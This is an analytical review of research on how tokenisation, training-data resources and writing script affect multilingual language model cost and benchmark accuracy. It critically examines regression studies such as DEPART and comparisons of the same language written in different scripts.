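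The number of merges a tokeniser has learned for a language affects token counts more than the total size of its vocabulary. In *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026), Llama 3.3 splits the Ukrainian word for "responsibility", *vidpovidalnist*, into four tokens and DeepSeek-V3 splits it into eight, although both vocabularies have about 128,000 entries. Ukrainian averages 18% more tokens per word than Polish, a related language with similarly complex grammar. Ovcharov attributes this to a shortage of Ukrainian text, since three large web collections contain 2.4 to 5.7 times as much Polish as Ukrainian. The difference in script is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Bulgarian, which is also written in Cyrillic, needs only about 4% more tokens per word than Polish.

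### Price and context

Fragmentation may make a language harder for a model to learn. It more certainly raises the price of processing a text and reduces how much text fits in the context window, which limits what a model can handle at once.

Arimbur and colleagues estimate the extra cost for a customer-service chatbot that handles 100,000 chats a month. In English, each chat takes 800 tokens of input and 400 of output, or 80 million and 40 million a month. In November 2026, GPT-5 mini cost $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. The monthly bill in English is therefore:

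80 × $0.25 + 40 × $2 = $100

In Odia, the premium of 5.01 multiplies both token counts:

400.8 × $0.25 + 200.4 × $2 = $501

The same chats would cost $157 in Hindi and $194 in Telugu. These estimates assume that the chatbot answers in the customer's language and that a premium measured on Wikipedia sentences also applies to chats. If the company added 1,000 tokens of instructions to each chat, always in English, each bill would rise by $25. The relative gap would narrow, and Odia would cost 4.2 times as much as English.

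The choice of model can affect cost more than the premium does. At list prices, Sarvam's larger model would handle the Odia chats for about $55, less than GPT-5 mini costs in English, if Sarvam's paid service uses the same tokeniser as the released version. This comparison does not account for the quality of the answers.

In long conversations, the cost gap between languages can exceed the token premium. *The Invisible Language Tax* simulates a program that resends the whole conversation at every turn, adding 5,000 tokens each time in English or 7,050 in French. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs twice as much per input token once a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. The French conversation crosses that limit at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41, so between those turns the French input costs 2.8 times as much as the English.

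A 128,000-token context window filled with French text holds as much content as 81,000 to 98,000 tokens of English, depending on the tokeniser. Filled with Odia text, it holds as much as about 25,500 tokens of English with GPT-5's tokeniser.

High token counts may have lowered accuracy in some languages in 2023, when ChatGPT's context window held only 4,096 tokens. Ahia and colleagues tested ChatGPT on summarising news articles, with worked examples in the prompt. Most Telugu and Amharic articles left no room for even one example. Examples improved ChatGPT's results in most languages where they fitted, so its results in Telugu and Amharic were probably worse without them. BLOOMZ, an open model, did not benefit from examples in any language. Context windows are now much larger, so the problem mainly affects long documents.

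Lundin and colleagues also claim that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost of training a model. They assume that all of the computation grows with the square of the text's length, but only attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others, grows that way. *The Invisible Language Tax* points out that attention is only part of the computation. Developers also usually cut training text into sequences of a fixed length, so doubling the number of tokens doubles the number of sequences and roughly doubles the cost.

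### Fertility and accuracy

A model can learn the meaning of a word directly if the word is a single token. If the word is split into several tokens, the model has to work out the meaning from their combination, and many of those tokens also occur in unrelated words. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) cites evidence that encoding a sequence of characters as one token instead of two can multiply the probability a model assigns to it by up to 17.

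Lundin and colleagues looked for an effect on accuracy in 16 African languages. They gave ten models translated multiple-choice questions in five subjects, such as geography and international law. For each model and subject, they fitted a straight line:

accuracy = a + b × fertility

The slope *b* was negative in all 50 regressions. It was statistically significant in 24, or in 12 after correction for the number of tests. The steepest slope was for Llama 3.1 405B in microeconomics, where each additional token per word was associated with 18.5 points lower accuracy. In 14 of the regressions, fertility explained less than a tenth of the variation in accuracy.

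The 50 negative slopes are weaker evidence than they seem because every regression uses the same few languages. A language with little training text is likely to have high fertility and low accuracy in every model, so it tilts all 50 lines in the same direction. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge this confound. Their reported statistics also imply that each regression used 17 languages, not 16. If the extra language is English or French, which they also tested, it would probably make the slopes steeper.

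Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, share a tokeniser. R1, which reasons before it answers, was 1.6 points better than V3 in English but 13.1 points better in the African languages. Its accuracy fell by an average of 5.6 points for each additional token per word, compared with 8.9 for V3. If fragmentation causes the loss, better reasoning can make up for part of it.

Chiu analysed the scores of seven models in 11 languages on MMLU-ProX, a translated exam. The analysis used a mixed-effects model, a regression that here gives each AI model its own baseline:

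score = baseline of the model + β × tokeniser measure + γ × log(model size)

The strongest predictor was the share of words that the tokeniser keeps whole. Scores were 5.7 points higher for each increase of one standard deviation in this share, and the estimate was 18.5 times its standard error. The coefficient for fertility was −1.3 and not significant (p = 0.065). Chiu then added the number of Wikipedia articles in each language as a rough measure of training data. This reduced the coefficient for whole words to 4.3, which was still significant, and raised the p-value for fertility to 0.14.

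The regression has a baseline for each model but none for each language. It therefore treats the seven Hindi scores as independent evidence about tokenisation, although anything else that makes Hindi hard would lower all seven. The true margin of error is much larger than the reported one. The estimated effect of the tokeniser also includes every other advantage of high-scoring languages that the Wikipedia count doesn't capture.

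Chiu tried to reduce the confounding by comparing five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which share the same tokeniser and mixture of training data. A tenfold increase in size raised the score by 34.9 points in English and 25.8 in Hindi. Across the 11 languages, this improvement had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the share of words the tokeniser kept whole, or 0.78 after adjustment for the number of Wikipedia articles.

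This comparison controls for differences between models but not between languages. Qwen's training data presumably contain much more English than Hindi, which could explain both why the tokeniser keeps more English words whole and why English improves faster. Chiu acknowledges this confound and describes all the findings as correlational. The comparison also uses only one tokeniser, so it cannot show how a better one would affect the results for Hindi.

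A more direct test keeps the language fixed and compares models with different tokenisers. Ovcharov gave seven models 347 questions on Ukrainian grammar and spelling. Fertility had a rank correlation of −0.43 with accuracy, which could easily be chance with so few models (p = 0.34). Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest fertility and the best score, 57.3%. Llama 3.3 had the second-lowest fertility but scored only 33.4%, while Mistral Large 3, which splits Ukrainian into more tokens, scored 51.0%. The models also differ in size, design and training data.

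Meister removed those differences by training small models that differed only in their tokenisers. Across 29 tokenisers, average fertility had almost no correlation with accuracy on a multilingual grammar test (−0.08). According to Meister, Ali and colleagues (2024) had similarly found, with an earlier set of trained models, that the choice of tokeniser affected performance considerably but that fertility did not reliably predict which tokeniser would do best. Both findings compare tokenisers with one another, so a language could still suffer if a tokeniser splits it much more than it splits other languages.

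### A case where fragmentation does no harm

Some models do very well on spelling and editing tests in Amharic, even though tokenisers fragment the language heavily. *EXECUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2025) tested models on spelling words and on inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping letters and words. Amharic averaged 7.7 tokens per word, because the tokenisers split most of its characters into three single-byte tokens. Llama 3.3 still scored 96.4% in Amharic, compared with 75.2% in English. Five of the seven models in the main comparison did better in Amharic than in English, though Qwen2.5-7B did much worse (41.9% against 62.1%).

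Splitting text into bytes probably helps a model work with letters, since it has no direct access to the letters in an English word that is a single token, but this is only part of the explanation. When Edman and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 English text as single bytes, it became better at changing letters but failed at almost all the tasks that change words, and its average fell to 39.4%. When they replaced each Latin letter in the English text with an Amharic character, it scored 98.0%.

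Edman and colleagues suspect that Llama does well on letter puzzles in Amharic because it hardly knows the language. In English, its tendency to produce real words interferes with instructions such as adding a *b* after every *e* in "there". The same model could therefore do badly on Amharic exam questions, which require knowledge of the language. More tokens per word do not lower accuracy on every task, and a high score on letter puzzles does not show that a model understands a language well.

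### Alternatives to counting words

Fertility exaggerates the gap for languages that put into one word what English says in several, as OpenAI's Turkish greeting illustrated. Swahili verbs do this too, as Lundin and colleagues note, so a regression on fertility partly measures differences in grammar.

The definition of a word matters most in languages written without spaces. Chiu split text at spaces, which in Japanese often leaves long stretches of text as one "word", and found that Qwen2.5 used 43 tokens per Japanese "word". Edman and colleagues used software that finds Japanese word boundaries, and their average over five tokenisers was 1.27 tokens per word, slightly below the English figure of 1.32. The share of words kept whole also depends on how words are defined, though Chiu's result for that measure hardly changed when Chinese, Japanese and Thai were excluded.

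Counting characters or bytes avoids the need to define a word but causes other distortions. A Chinese character carries much more meaning than a Latin letter, so comparing characters per token overstates how many more tokens Chinese needs. In Chiu's data, Qwen2.5 averages 1.7 characters per token in Chinese and 5.1 in English, a threefold difference. Qwen3's tokeniser gives the same results in that data, but on translated news *The Invisible Language Tax* found that it needed only 3% more tokens for Chinese than for English.

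Bytes per token can also overstate a tokeniser's efficiency in a language. In OpenAI's greeting, the company's newer tokeniser covers twice as many bytes per token in Hindi as in English, but needs more tokens for the Hindi version.

Ahia and colleagues counted tokens per translated sentence for these reasons, and the token premium rests on the same idea. However, a tokeniser that uses many tokens for English gets a low premium. Sarvam-1 has a premium of only 1.07 for Marathi, but it needs 17% more tokens for English than GPT-4o does. Arimbur and colleagues therefore also divide the Marathi count by GPT-4o's English count, which gives 1.25. Similarly, Claude's current tokeniser has a lower French premium (1.45) than Llama 3's (1.58), but it uses about 84,000 tokens for an English text that takes the other tokenisers 52,000 to 54,000.

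Part of a premium can also come from the translation being longer than the original. The French version of the news texts has 1.18 times as many characters as the English original, and the tokenisers use between 1.11 and 1.33 times as many tokens per character for French as for English. Multiplying the two gives French premiums of 1.31 to 1.58. A tokeniser that used the same number of tokens per character in both languages would still have a French premium of 1.18 on these texts.

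These counts don't measure where a tokeniser cuts a word. Arimbur and colleagues found that in Hindi and Marathi, at most 35% of cuts inside words fell between meaningful parts, such as a stem and its ending. According to Meister, earlier research found that better-placed cuts did not consistently predict better performance, although they might help a model learn.

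## Regressions that combine tier, script and tokenisation

Early surveys compared scores with one explanation at a time. *MEGA* (Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's models and others on 16 datasets covering 70 languages. On six tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse in languages where its tokeniser had higher fertility. On four tasks, OpenAI's models did better in languages with more training text. OpenAI had not published their training data, so the researchers used figures for the older GPT-3.

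Ahuja and colleagues warned that fertility and the amount of training text were probably correlated. They also found that fertility could not explain the gap between French and Japanese. The two languages had similar fertility, but GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 72.1% in French and 67% in Japanese at recognising paraphrases. GPT-3's training data contained about 3.5 billion tokens of French and 214 million of Japanese. The gap is consistent with an effect of training text, but the languages also differ in script and grammar. A regression with several variables is meant to make this kind of comparison across all languages at once.

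### Dividing a score among language, model and test

A benchmark score depends on the language, the model and the test, and a multilevel regression estimates all three effects together. Suppose the average score is 60%. One test is 10 points harder than average, one model is 5 points better than average, and one language is 8 points worse. The regression predicts 60 − 10 + 5 − 8 = 47%. If the model scores 50%, the 3-point difference is noise or an effect specific to that combination of language, model and test.

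The regression is multilevel because it also estimates how widely the effects of, say, languages vary, and pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. In an invented example, language effects and the noise in each score both have a standard deviation of 8 points. A language that scores 10 points below expectation on a single test gets an estimated effect of −5. If it averages 10 points below expectation over 15 tests, the estimate is −9.4.

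Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, fitted a simple version of such a regression to 1,364 published *MEGA* scores. Haitian Creole ranked among the top 10 languages by average score, but only because it appeared in a single, easy test, on which GPT-4 scored 99.6% in English. After adjusting for test difficulty, they ranked it 34th. The method gave similar rankings on two other benchmark collections (rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.79 with the *MEGA* ranking).

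This ranks languages more fairly but does not explain the ranking, because the regression contains no information about the languages beyond their names. It also has no **interactions**, which are effects specific to a combination, such as one model being unusually good at Hindi. Hu and colleagues left them out because many benchmarks do not publish each model's score in each language.

### Seven models and 63 languages

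In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) added language features and interactions. They tested seven open models with between 3.5 and 122 billion parameters: two from Qwen, two from Cohere, two from the Indian company Sarvam, and GPT-OSS-20B. They classed nine benchmarks, covering 63 languages, as tests of "understanding" and six, covering 62, as tests of "reasoning". The understanding benchmarks mostly use multiple-choice questions about knowledge.

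On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), the models' agreement on which languages were difficult ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, with a median of about 0.75. The gaps are therefore systematic. This doesn't show that the languages themselves cause the gaps, because a bad translation also lowers every model's score, as the errors in MGSM did.

The main analysis has three steps, each a larger regression than the last:

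1. The first regression contains only the test, the language, the model and noise.
2. The second adds six features of each language: its Joshi class, its distance from English in grammar, in sounds and in geography, its script and its language family.
3. The third adds two measurements of each model in each language, which are fertility and similarity to English inside the model. It also adds interactions between model, language and test, and lets the effect of fertility differ from model to model.

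To measure similarity to English, the researchers gave each model the same sentences in English and in translation and recorded the activity in its middle layer. Similarity is high if the sentences' activity patterns relate to one another in the same way in both languages. For example, two sentences that produce similar activity in English would also do so in Hindi.

Their headline figure compares the spread of the language effects in the first two steps:

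share explained = 1 − (spread after step 2 / spread after step 1)²

Spread here means the standard deviation.

| | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of language effects, step 1 | 7.8 points | 8.8 points |
| Spread of language effects, step 2 | 3.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Share explained | 79% | 92% |
| 90% interval for the share | 57% to 93% | 73% to 99% |

Putting the two spreads directly into the formula gives 80% and 94%. The published shares, 79% and 92%, differ slightly because they are averages over the plausible values of both spreads. The discussion in *DEPART* lists similarity to English among the features that account for these shares, but the shares come from step 2, before similarity is added.

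### How much the categories explain by themselves

The 79% is the combined figure for all six features, so it doesn't show how much resources, script and family each contribute.

Script and family also add many coefficients to the regression, because every category except a baseline needs its own. Uppadhyay and colleagues give three counts of the categories: 7 scripts and 8 families, 15 and 17, and about 18 and 19. With the largest counts, script needs 17 coefficients and family 18, and the other four features bring the total to 39 for 63 languages. In an ordinary regression, 39 columns of random numbers would on average explain 39/62 = 63% of the variation between 63 languages. With the smallest counts, the figure would be 27%.

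The measure in *DEPART* is less vulnerable to this problem because it estimates how much languages still vary and accounts for uncertainty in the coefficients. Useless categories should therefore mainly widen the interval, which is wide, rather than raise the estimated share.

Scripts with only one language are a more serious problem. The coefficient for Khmer script, for example, can absorb everything unusual about Khmer, so Khmer provides almost no information about how much languages still vary in step 2. That estimate comes mainly from languages that share a script, such as the European languages in the Latin alphabet, whereas the estimate in step 1 comes from all the languages. If languages with their own scripts are more varied, the comparison overstates how much the features explain. The published figures are not enough to calculate how much of the 79% this accounts for. Removing script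 and family in turn, and predicting languages left out when fitting the regression, would give a better idea.

The researchers met an extreme form of the problem when they tried the same analysis on translation and summarisation. Their data covered 12 South Asian languages in 10 scripts, nine of which had only one language each. Adding the language features should have reduced the spread of the language effects, but the spread increased from 1.4 to 30.4 points. They rightly discarded the result and attributed it to the single-language scripts. The main analysis has more languages per script, but probably still contains many scripts with one language, as the Aya list does.

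They also trained a model based on decision trees to predict scores it had not seen. Its average error was 4.0 points for understanding and 6.9 for reasoning. But they hid a language's scores on only one benchmark at a time, so the model could still learn from that language's scores on the others. They also did not compare the model with a simpler method.

The 92% for reasoning has another weakness. Of the six reasoning tests, Belebele covers 62 languages and the others cover 6 to 11 each. Belebele is therefore the only reasoning test for perhaps half the languages, and it tests reading comprehension. The 92% may be weak evidence of how well the features predict a model's ability to do maths in those languages.

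### What happens to the effect of resources

The effect of resource class shrinks when the regression also includes fertility and similarity to English. The table shows the difference in score associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in resource class, with 90% intervals where the paper gives them.

| | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2, language features only | 3.8 points | 5.7 points |
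| Step 3, with fertility and similarity | 2.2 points (−0.5 to 5.0) | 3.7 points (0.2 to 7.0) |

The estimate falls by 42% for understanding and 35% for reasoning. Similarity to English has a much larger coefficient. An increase of one standard deviation is associated with 6.5 more points on understanding and 9.4 more on reasoning. According to Uppadhyay and colleagues, resource class is a rough predictor of similarity, so the two variables overlap in the differences they explain.

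Whether this makes resources less important depends on what the similarity measures. It could be a mediator, as fertility is. A model trained on more Nepali text might represent Nepali sentences much as it represents English ones, and so be able to apply what it learned in English. In that case, step 3 removes part of the effect of Nepali text, and the 3.8 points in step 2 are closer to the total effect.

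Similarity could also be a result of how well the model handles the language. The better a model handles Nepali, the more similarly it will probably process a Nepali sentence and its English translation. Similarity would then measure much the same thing as the benchmarks, and would predict scores without affecting them.

Uppadhyay and colleagues call similarity the "most robust single lever" for improving scores, partly because it predicts results on understanding, reasoning and text generation alike, though they say the evidence is correlational. Similarity would also predict all three if it were only a symptom of general competence, so this consistency is not evidence for their reading. If similarity is a mediator, training a model to represent Nepali more like English should raise its Nepali scores. If it is only a symptom, such training could increase similarity without raising the scores.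 In either case, the drop from 3.8 to 2.2 points is not evidence that training text matters less than people thought.

The resource scale is also doubtful. The regression treats the steps between classes as equal, so moving from class 1 to 2 counts as much as moving from 4 to 5. According to the paper, English is the only class 5 language in its data. But Joshi and colleagues put seven languages in class 5, including Spanish and Japanese, which are in MGSM, one of the 15 benchmarks. Either the researchers coded the classes differently or the statement is wrong.

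If English is the only language in class 5, it has a large influence on the result. Average understanding scores rise from 43.2% in class 1 to 54.2% in class 4 and 68.0% in class 5, so more than half of the total rise would be the difference between English and the class 4 languages. English has the most text, but these models also handle it best for other reasons, and its distance from English is zero by definition.

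### Why fertility looks unimportant

In step 3, the average effect of fertility is not statistically clear in either group of tests. An increase of one standard deviation is associated with scores 2.1 points lower on understanding (90% interval −5.0 to 0.5) and 5.1 points lower on reasoning (−11.2 to 0.7). The reasoning estimate is larger than the 3.7 points for resource class, but less precise.

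The imprecision comes largely from differences between models. The regression estimates a separate slope for each model, which is the change in its score per standard deviation of fertility. For reasoning, the slopes have an average of −5.1 points and a standard deviation of 5.8, so models within one standard deviation of the average would range from losing 10.9 points to gaining 0.7. With so much variation and only seven models, the average slope is hard to estimate.

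The average slope in Uppadhyay and colleagues' figures is well below zero, which suggests that the opposing effects do not cancel out, although the paper says they do. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, about four in five models do worse with higher fertility, some of them much worse.

Differences between slopes account for 12.1% of the variance in reasoning scores but only 1.4% of the variance in understanding scores. The table gives the full breakdown.

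| Source of variation | Understanding (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 66.7 | 12.7 |
| Combination of model and test | 13.6 | 46.3 |
| Differences between models in the effect of fertility | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Combination of model and language | 6.9 | 9.4 |
| Combination of test and language | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Language | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Noise | 6.3 | 13.8 |

*DEPART* presents these as shares of the total variance, but the table leaves out the differences between tests and everything that the language features, fertility and similarity explain on average. The 1.5% for language is what remains after the regression accounts for those features, so it does not mean that language hardly matters. For the same reason, 12.1% is a share of the remaining variance, not of all differences in reasoning scores.

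On reasoning tests, combinations of model and test explain the largest share of the variation in scores. A model that does well on maths may do badly on common sense, so a single average for "multilingual reasoning" hides most of the differences between models.

The slopes may differ for reasons other than the tokeniser. Fertility may predict scores partly because it reflects how much attention a company paid to a language, and this link may be stronger for some companies' models than for others. The two Qwen models share a tokeniser, as do the two Sarvam models, so the tokeniser cannot explain any difference in slope within either pair.

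Uppadhyay and colleagues measure fertility as tokens per word, splitting text into words at spaces. This gives enormous fertility to languages written without spaces, as Chiu's figures for Japanese showed. Models often do well in Chinese and Japanese, so these inflated values probably make high fertility look less harmful than it is.

### The same variables in other regressions

Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, tried to avoid confounding by choosing their languages carefully. They turned 100 school maths problems into templates in 15 languages and generated 20 versions of each template with different details. Five of the languages, from Icelandic to English, are Germanic and share a script but differ greatly in resources. Hindi and Marathi also share a script, Devanagari, but differ in resource level.

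The regression predicts whether a model solves each problem. Of the language features, a language's number of pages in Common Crawl had the largest effect. A one-standard-deviation increase in page count (on a logarithmic scale) multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a 50% chance to 68%. A one-standard-deviation increase in grammatical distance from English would lower a 50% chance to 44%.

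This is better evidence for an effect of resources than the result in *DEPART*, because the design partly separates resources from script and family. The main regression does not include script, and even if it did, a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed with only 15 languages. Seven of them use a script other than Latin, and Arabic, Chinese and Japanese are each the only language in their script.

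Enevoldsen and colleagues also found that resources mattered less in larger models and in models that reason before answering. The features in their regression explained 92% of the variation in average difficulty between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how particular models did in particular languages.

They also treated fertility differently, subtracting each language's average across models so that only the differences between tokenisers remained. This removes anything that makes a language hard for all models, such as a general lack of text. Fertility measured this way was not among the largest effects they report. But the method also removes any harm that high fertility causes across all models, so it can't show whether models do worse on Marathi because all their tokenisers fragment it.

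In *What Determines Multilingual LLM Performance?* (March 2026), Guo and Sasano reported that grammatical distance from English matters about as much as resources. They tested six open models in 37 languages, each making up more than 0.1% of Common Crawl. Depending on the model and task, scores correlated with grammatical distance at between −0.41 and −0.78, and with the logarithm of the number of web pages at between 0.20 and 0.82. Korean did worse in round-trip translation than its amount of web text would predict, which they attributed to its grammar.

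They then combined the two measures into one:

combined measure = α × 10 × (1 − grammatical distance) + (1 − α) × log₁₀(web pages)

The weight α runs from 0 to 1, and for each model and task they chose the value that gave the highest correlation with the scores. The combination always did at least as well as either measure alone, which the method guarantees because α = 0 uses only web pages and α = 1 only grammar. The size of the improvement is more informative. For Mistral-7B on a translated exam, the correlation was 0.73 for grammar alone (ignoring the sign), 0.69 for web pages alone and 0.84 for the two together. For Gemma-3-12B on round-trip translation, adding web pages to grammar left the correlation at 0.72.

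The comparison includes neither script nor tokenisation. Japanese, Korean and Hindi are grammatically far from English and also use other scripts, so some of the effect attributed to grammatical distance may be an effect of script. In *DEPART*, which includes script and language family, the same kind of distance had no clear effect on either group of tests, and its coefficient for reasoning was even positive. The estimated importance of grammar therefore depends heavily on which other variables are in the regression, and the same may be true of resources.

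### When competence is one of the controls

A regression with a different outcome shows how much the choice of controls matters. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar a model's answers are when it is given the same open-ended prompt many times. The study gave 23 open models 30 prompts in each of 13 languages, collected 50 answers to each prompt and compared them with answers from about three people. On a scale where identical answers score 1, the models' answers averaged 0.857 and the people's 0.657. The gap ranged from 0.076 in Basque to 0.270 in Russian.

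To explain it, they used 21 of the models and the 12 languages other than English. Their regression had four main variables:

- the model's competence in the language, measured by how well it translates into it from English
- resources, measured by the number of Wikipedia articles
- the token premium, which they call fertility
- the variety of word forms in the language

Only competence had a clear effect. The more competent a model was in a language, the more its answers resembled one another. Davey and colleagues conclude that competence matters far more than properties of the language itself.

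For resources, that conclusion goes too far. A model's competence in a language presumably depends on how much of that language it trained on, which makes competence a mediator. Holding it fixed removes the main way resources could affect the answers.

One of Davey and colleagues' checks supports this. They measured competence relative to each language's average, so that it no longer reflected differences between languages. The coefficient for resources then rose from 0.020 to 0.031 in their main measure of similarity, and it became significant in all three measures. They discount the result because the coefficient for resources now also picks up the part of competence that varies between languages, but an estimate of the total effect of resources should include that part.

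The test is also much less able to detect an effect of resources than one of competence, because competence has a separate value for each of the 252 combinations of model and language, while resources have only 12 values. In a regression with all four variables, the coefficient for resources was 0.023, almost two-thirds of the 0.036 for competence, but only competence was significant. The researchers describe Basque as the only truly low-resource language in the study, so the study provides little evidence about low-resource languages in general.

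### A case where the cause is known

Sometimes no regression can separate resources from script. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a way to hide a watermark in a finished text by replacing characters with lookalikes. For example, a program can replace the Latin *a* with the Cyrillic *а*, which computers store as a different character. It can also insert invisible characters. Someone with the right key can later check for the pattern of changes.

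The researchers calculated how many bits of hidden information each character can carry in 40 language varieties and 24 scripts. A character with *k* interchangeable forms carries log₂(*k*) bits. English and Swahili average 7.09 bits per character, while Khmer averages 2.14. The difference arises mainly because Unicode, the standard that numbers all characters, contains many lookalikes for Latin letters but few for Khmer ones.

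Capacity rises with resource class across the 24 scripts (rank correlation 0.54, 95% interval 0.14 to 0.83), even though the calculation doesn't involve a language model, a tokeniser or the amount of text in a language. Someone who saw only this correlation might conclude that a lack of data weakens watermarks.

Among the 11 languages in the Latin script, the correlation between resource class and capacity is only 0.095 (p = 0.78). Arabic, Persian and Urdu share a script, and their capacities differ by only 0.29 bits even though they are in three different resource classes. Script accounts for 96% of the variation in capacity. These results suggest that resource class correlates with capacity only because low-resource languages tend to use scripts with few lookalikes.

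The correlations alone cannot prove this, because one of them is based on only 11 languages. Its value is 0.095, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.7, which includes the 0.54 found across scripts. Nemecek and colleagues also say that they cannot separate script from resource class at the level of scripts, because 20 of the 24 scripts have only one language.

The formula settles the question here because it contains the characters of each language and nothing about its resources. Nobody has such a formula for a model's exam scores. A correlation of 0.54 between tier and accuracy across scripts could come from training text, script or both, and the scores alone would look much the same in each case.

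### What a tier coefficient can show

A significant coefficient for tier means that higher-tier languages score better than lower-tier languages that match them on the other variables in the regression. This is useful for prediction. Enevoldsen and colleagues could predict a model's accuracy in a language left out of the regression to within about 6 points, and to within 4.2 points after testing the model on ten templates in that language. A developer could use these predictions to decide which languages to test first.

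The tier coefficient in *DEPART*, 3.8 points per standard deviation, comes from comparing different languages, so it does not show how much a model would improve with more text in one language. Languages in higher classes also have better translations, better-written web pages and more attention from developers, whereas adding a billion tokens of Khmer would change only the amount of text. A significant tier coefficient also does not rule out an effect of script.

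A coefficient that is close to zero or not significant can have several explanations. Resources may have little effect, or the regression may hold fixed something that resources influence, such as fertility or competence. The regression may also include too few languages, or languages whose tier and script nearly always go together, which makes the interval wide. In step 3 of *DEPART*, for example, the interval for understanding runs from −0.5 to 5.0 points, so the result is compatible both with no effect and with one as large as the 3.8 points from step 2.

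A non-significant coefficient is good evidence against an effect only if its confidence interval excludes every effect large enough to matter and the regression does not control for mediators. None of the non-significant results described here for resources meets both conditions.

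## The same language written in two scripts

Regressions can't easily separate the effect of script from the effect of resources, because many scripts in the data are used by only one language. Researchers can instead keep the language and content the same and change only the script. For example, they can give a model the same questions in each script that Punjabi speakers use and compare the scores. Grammar and question difficulty are the same in every version, so they can't cause a difference in scores.

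When the same language is written in two scripts, other things change along with the script. The model has usually trained on much more text in one script than in the other. Spelling may be standard in one and improvised in the other, as when people type Hindi in Latin letters. The script also determines which languages share tokens with the text, so Kazakh shares tokens with Russian when written in Cyrillic and with Turkish when written in Latin letters. A model can therefore do worse on a language in Latin letters than in its usual script, which a general advantage for Latin script would not predict.

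This kind of test measures how switching scripts affects a model that has already been trained. To measure the effect of choosing a different script before training, researchers need to train models on each version of the text.

### The "script tax"

Dixit and Dixit use the term "script tax" for the disadvantage of an unfavourable writing system. They ran pairs of sentences with the same content in two spellings through mBERT and XLM-R, multilingual models from 2018 and 2019 that fill in missing words instead of writing text. One spelling needed 6.73 to 6.85 tokens per word and the other 2.10 to 2.35. They call this a 3.4-fold increase, but their figures give a ratio of at most 3.3.

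Processing slowed from about 3.8 sentences per second to 0.23, a factor of 16.5. The 3.3-fold increase in tokens can't account for all of this slowdown. Even if all the computation grew with the square of the number of tokens, the model would slow by a factor of only about 11.

They also measured bits per character, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One bit corresponds to a choice between two equally likely characters, and each additional bit doubles the number of candidates. Bits per character rose from 8.06 to 9.65 for mBERT (19.7%) and from 12.19 to 17.94 for XLM-R (47.1%).

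These values are too high to believe, since 17.94 bits would mean choosing among about 250,000 equally likely characters. *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script* (2020) reported 1.64 bits per character for Bengali in its own script and 2.15 to 2.58 for Bengali in Latin letters. Dixit and Dixit never name their language or its two scripts. When they converted sentences to the other script and back, they found about 31 errors per 100 characters. This suggests that the paired sentences were far from identical in content, although Dixit and Dixit take it as a sign that conversion errors do not dominate the results.

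The Bengali figures are a better guide to how much worse models do on romanised text, although they also come from older models. The romanised text needed 43% to 71% more bits per character of the original Bengali, a measure that keeps longer spellings from looking easier. Part of that increase arises because people romanise the same word in different ways, which makes the text harder for any model to predict.

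### Languages with two or more living scripts

*Processing Inconsistency Predicts Language Competence* (Galyukshev and Alimova, 2026) tested 11 newer open models on multiple-choice questions about school subjects in Turkic languages. Four of the languages had identical questions in two scripts. The table shows the score in the non-Latin script minus the score in the Latin one, in percentage points.

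| Language | Non-Latin script | All 11 models | Without two models | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakh | Cyrillic | +7.6 | +11.7 | +8.8 |
| Uyghur | Arabic | −0.3 | +1.9 | +7.5 |
| Crimean Tatar | Cyrillic | −2.5 | −1.9 | +0.8 |
| Uzbek | Cyrillic | −2.7 | −1.4 | +0.1 |

Only the Kazakh difference is statistically significant across the 11 models, and it favours Cyrillic. The fourth column leaves out Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-1B. In at least one language or script, more than 60% of each model's answers were unreadable to the scoring program, and Galyukshev and Alimova counted such answers as wrong. Only these two models did better in Kazakh when it was written in Latin script. Qwen3.5-35B, the strongest model in the study, did not do better in Latin script in any of the four languages.

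The amount of text in each script probably matters more than the tokens that Cyrillic text shares with Russian. People in Kazakhstan still write mostly in Cyrillic, whereas plenty of Uzbek text exists in Latin letters. Galyukshev and Alimova suggest that Cyrillic Kazakh benefits from the shared tokens, but Cyrillic Uzbek and Crimean Tatar share tokens with Russian too, and on average the models did slightly worse on them than on the Latin versions.

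Punjabi is written in Gurmukhi in India, in Shahmukhi (a form of Arabic script) in Pakistan, and in Latin letters online. *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (Singh, Pawar and Reddiboina, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on 375 image questions in all three scripts. The table gives average accuracy across the models.

| | Gurmukhi (%) | Shahmukhi (%) | Latin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
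| Question only | 55.2 | 50.9 | 48.2 |
| Question and image | 76.3 | 68.6 | 74.1 |

Images raised accuracy by 25.9 points in Latin letters but only 17.7 in Shahmukhi, so the Latin version almost caught up with Gurmukhi while Shahmukhi fell further behind. These results contradict Singh and colleagues' conclusion that images help equally in every script and so do not close the gap. Differences in wording may explain part of the Shahmukhi gap, because the team wrote the questions in Gurmukhi and Latin letters and a consultant then translated them into Shahmukhi.

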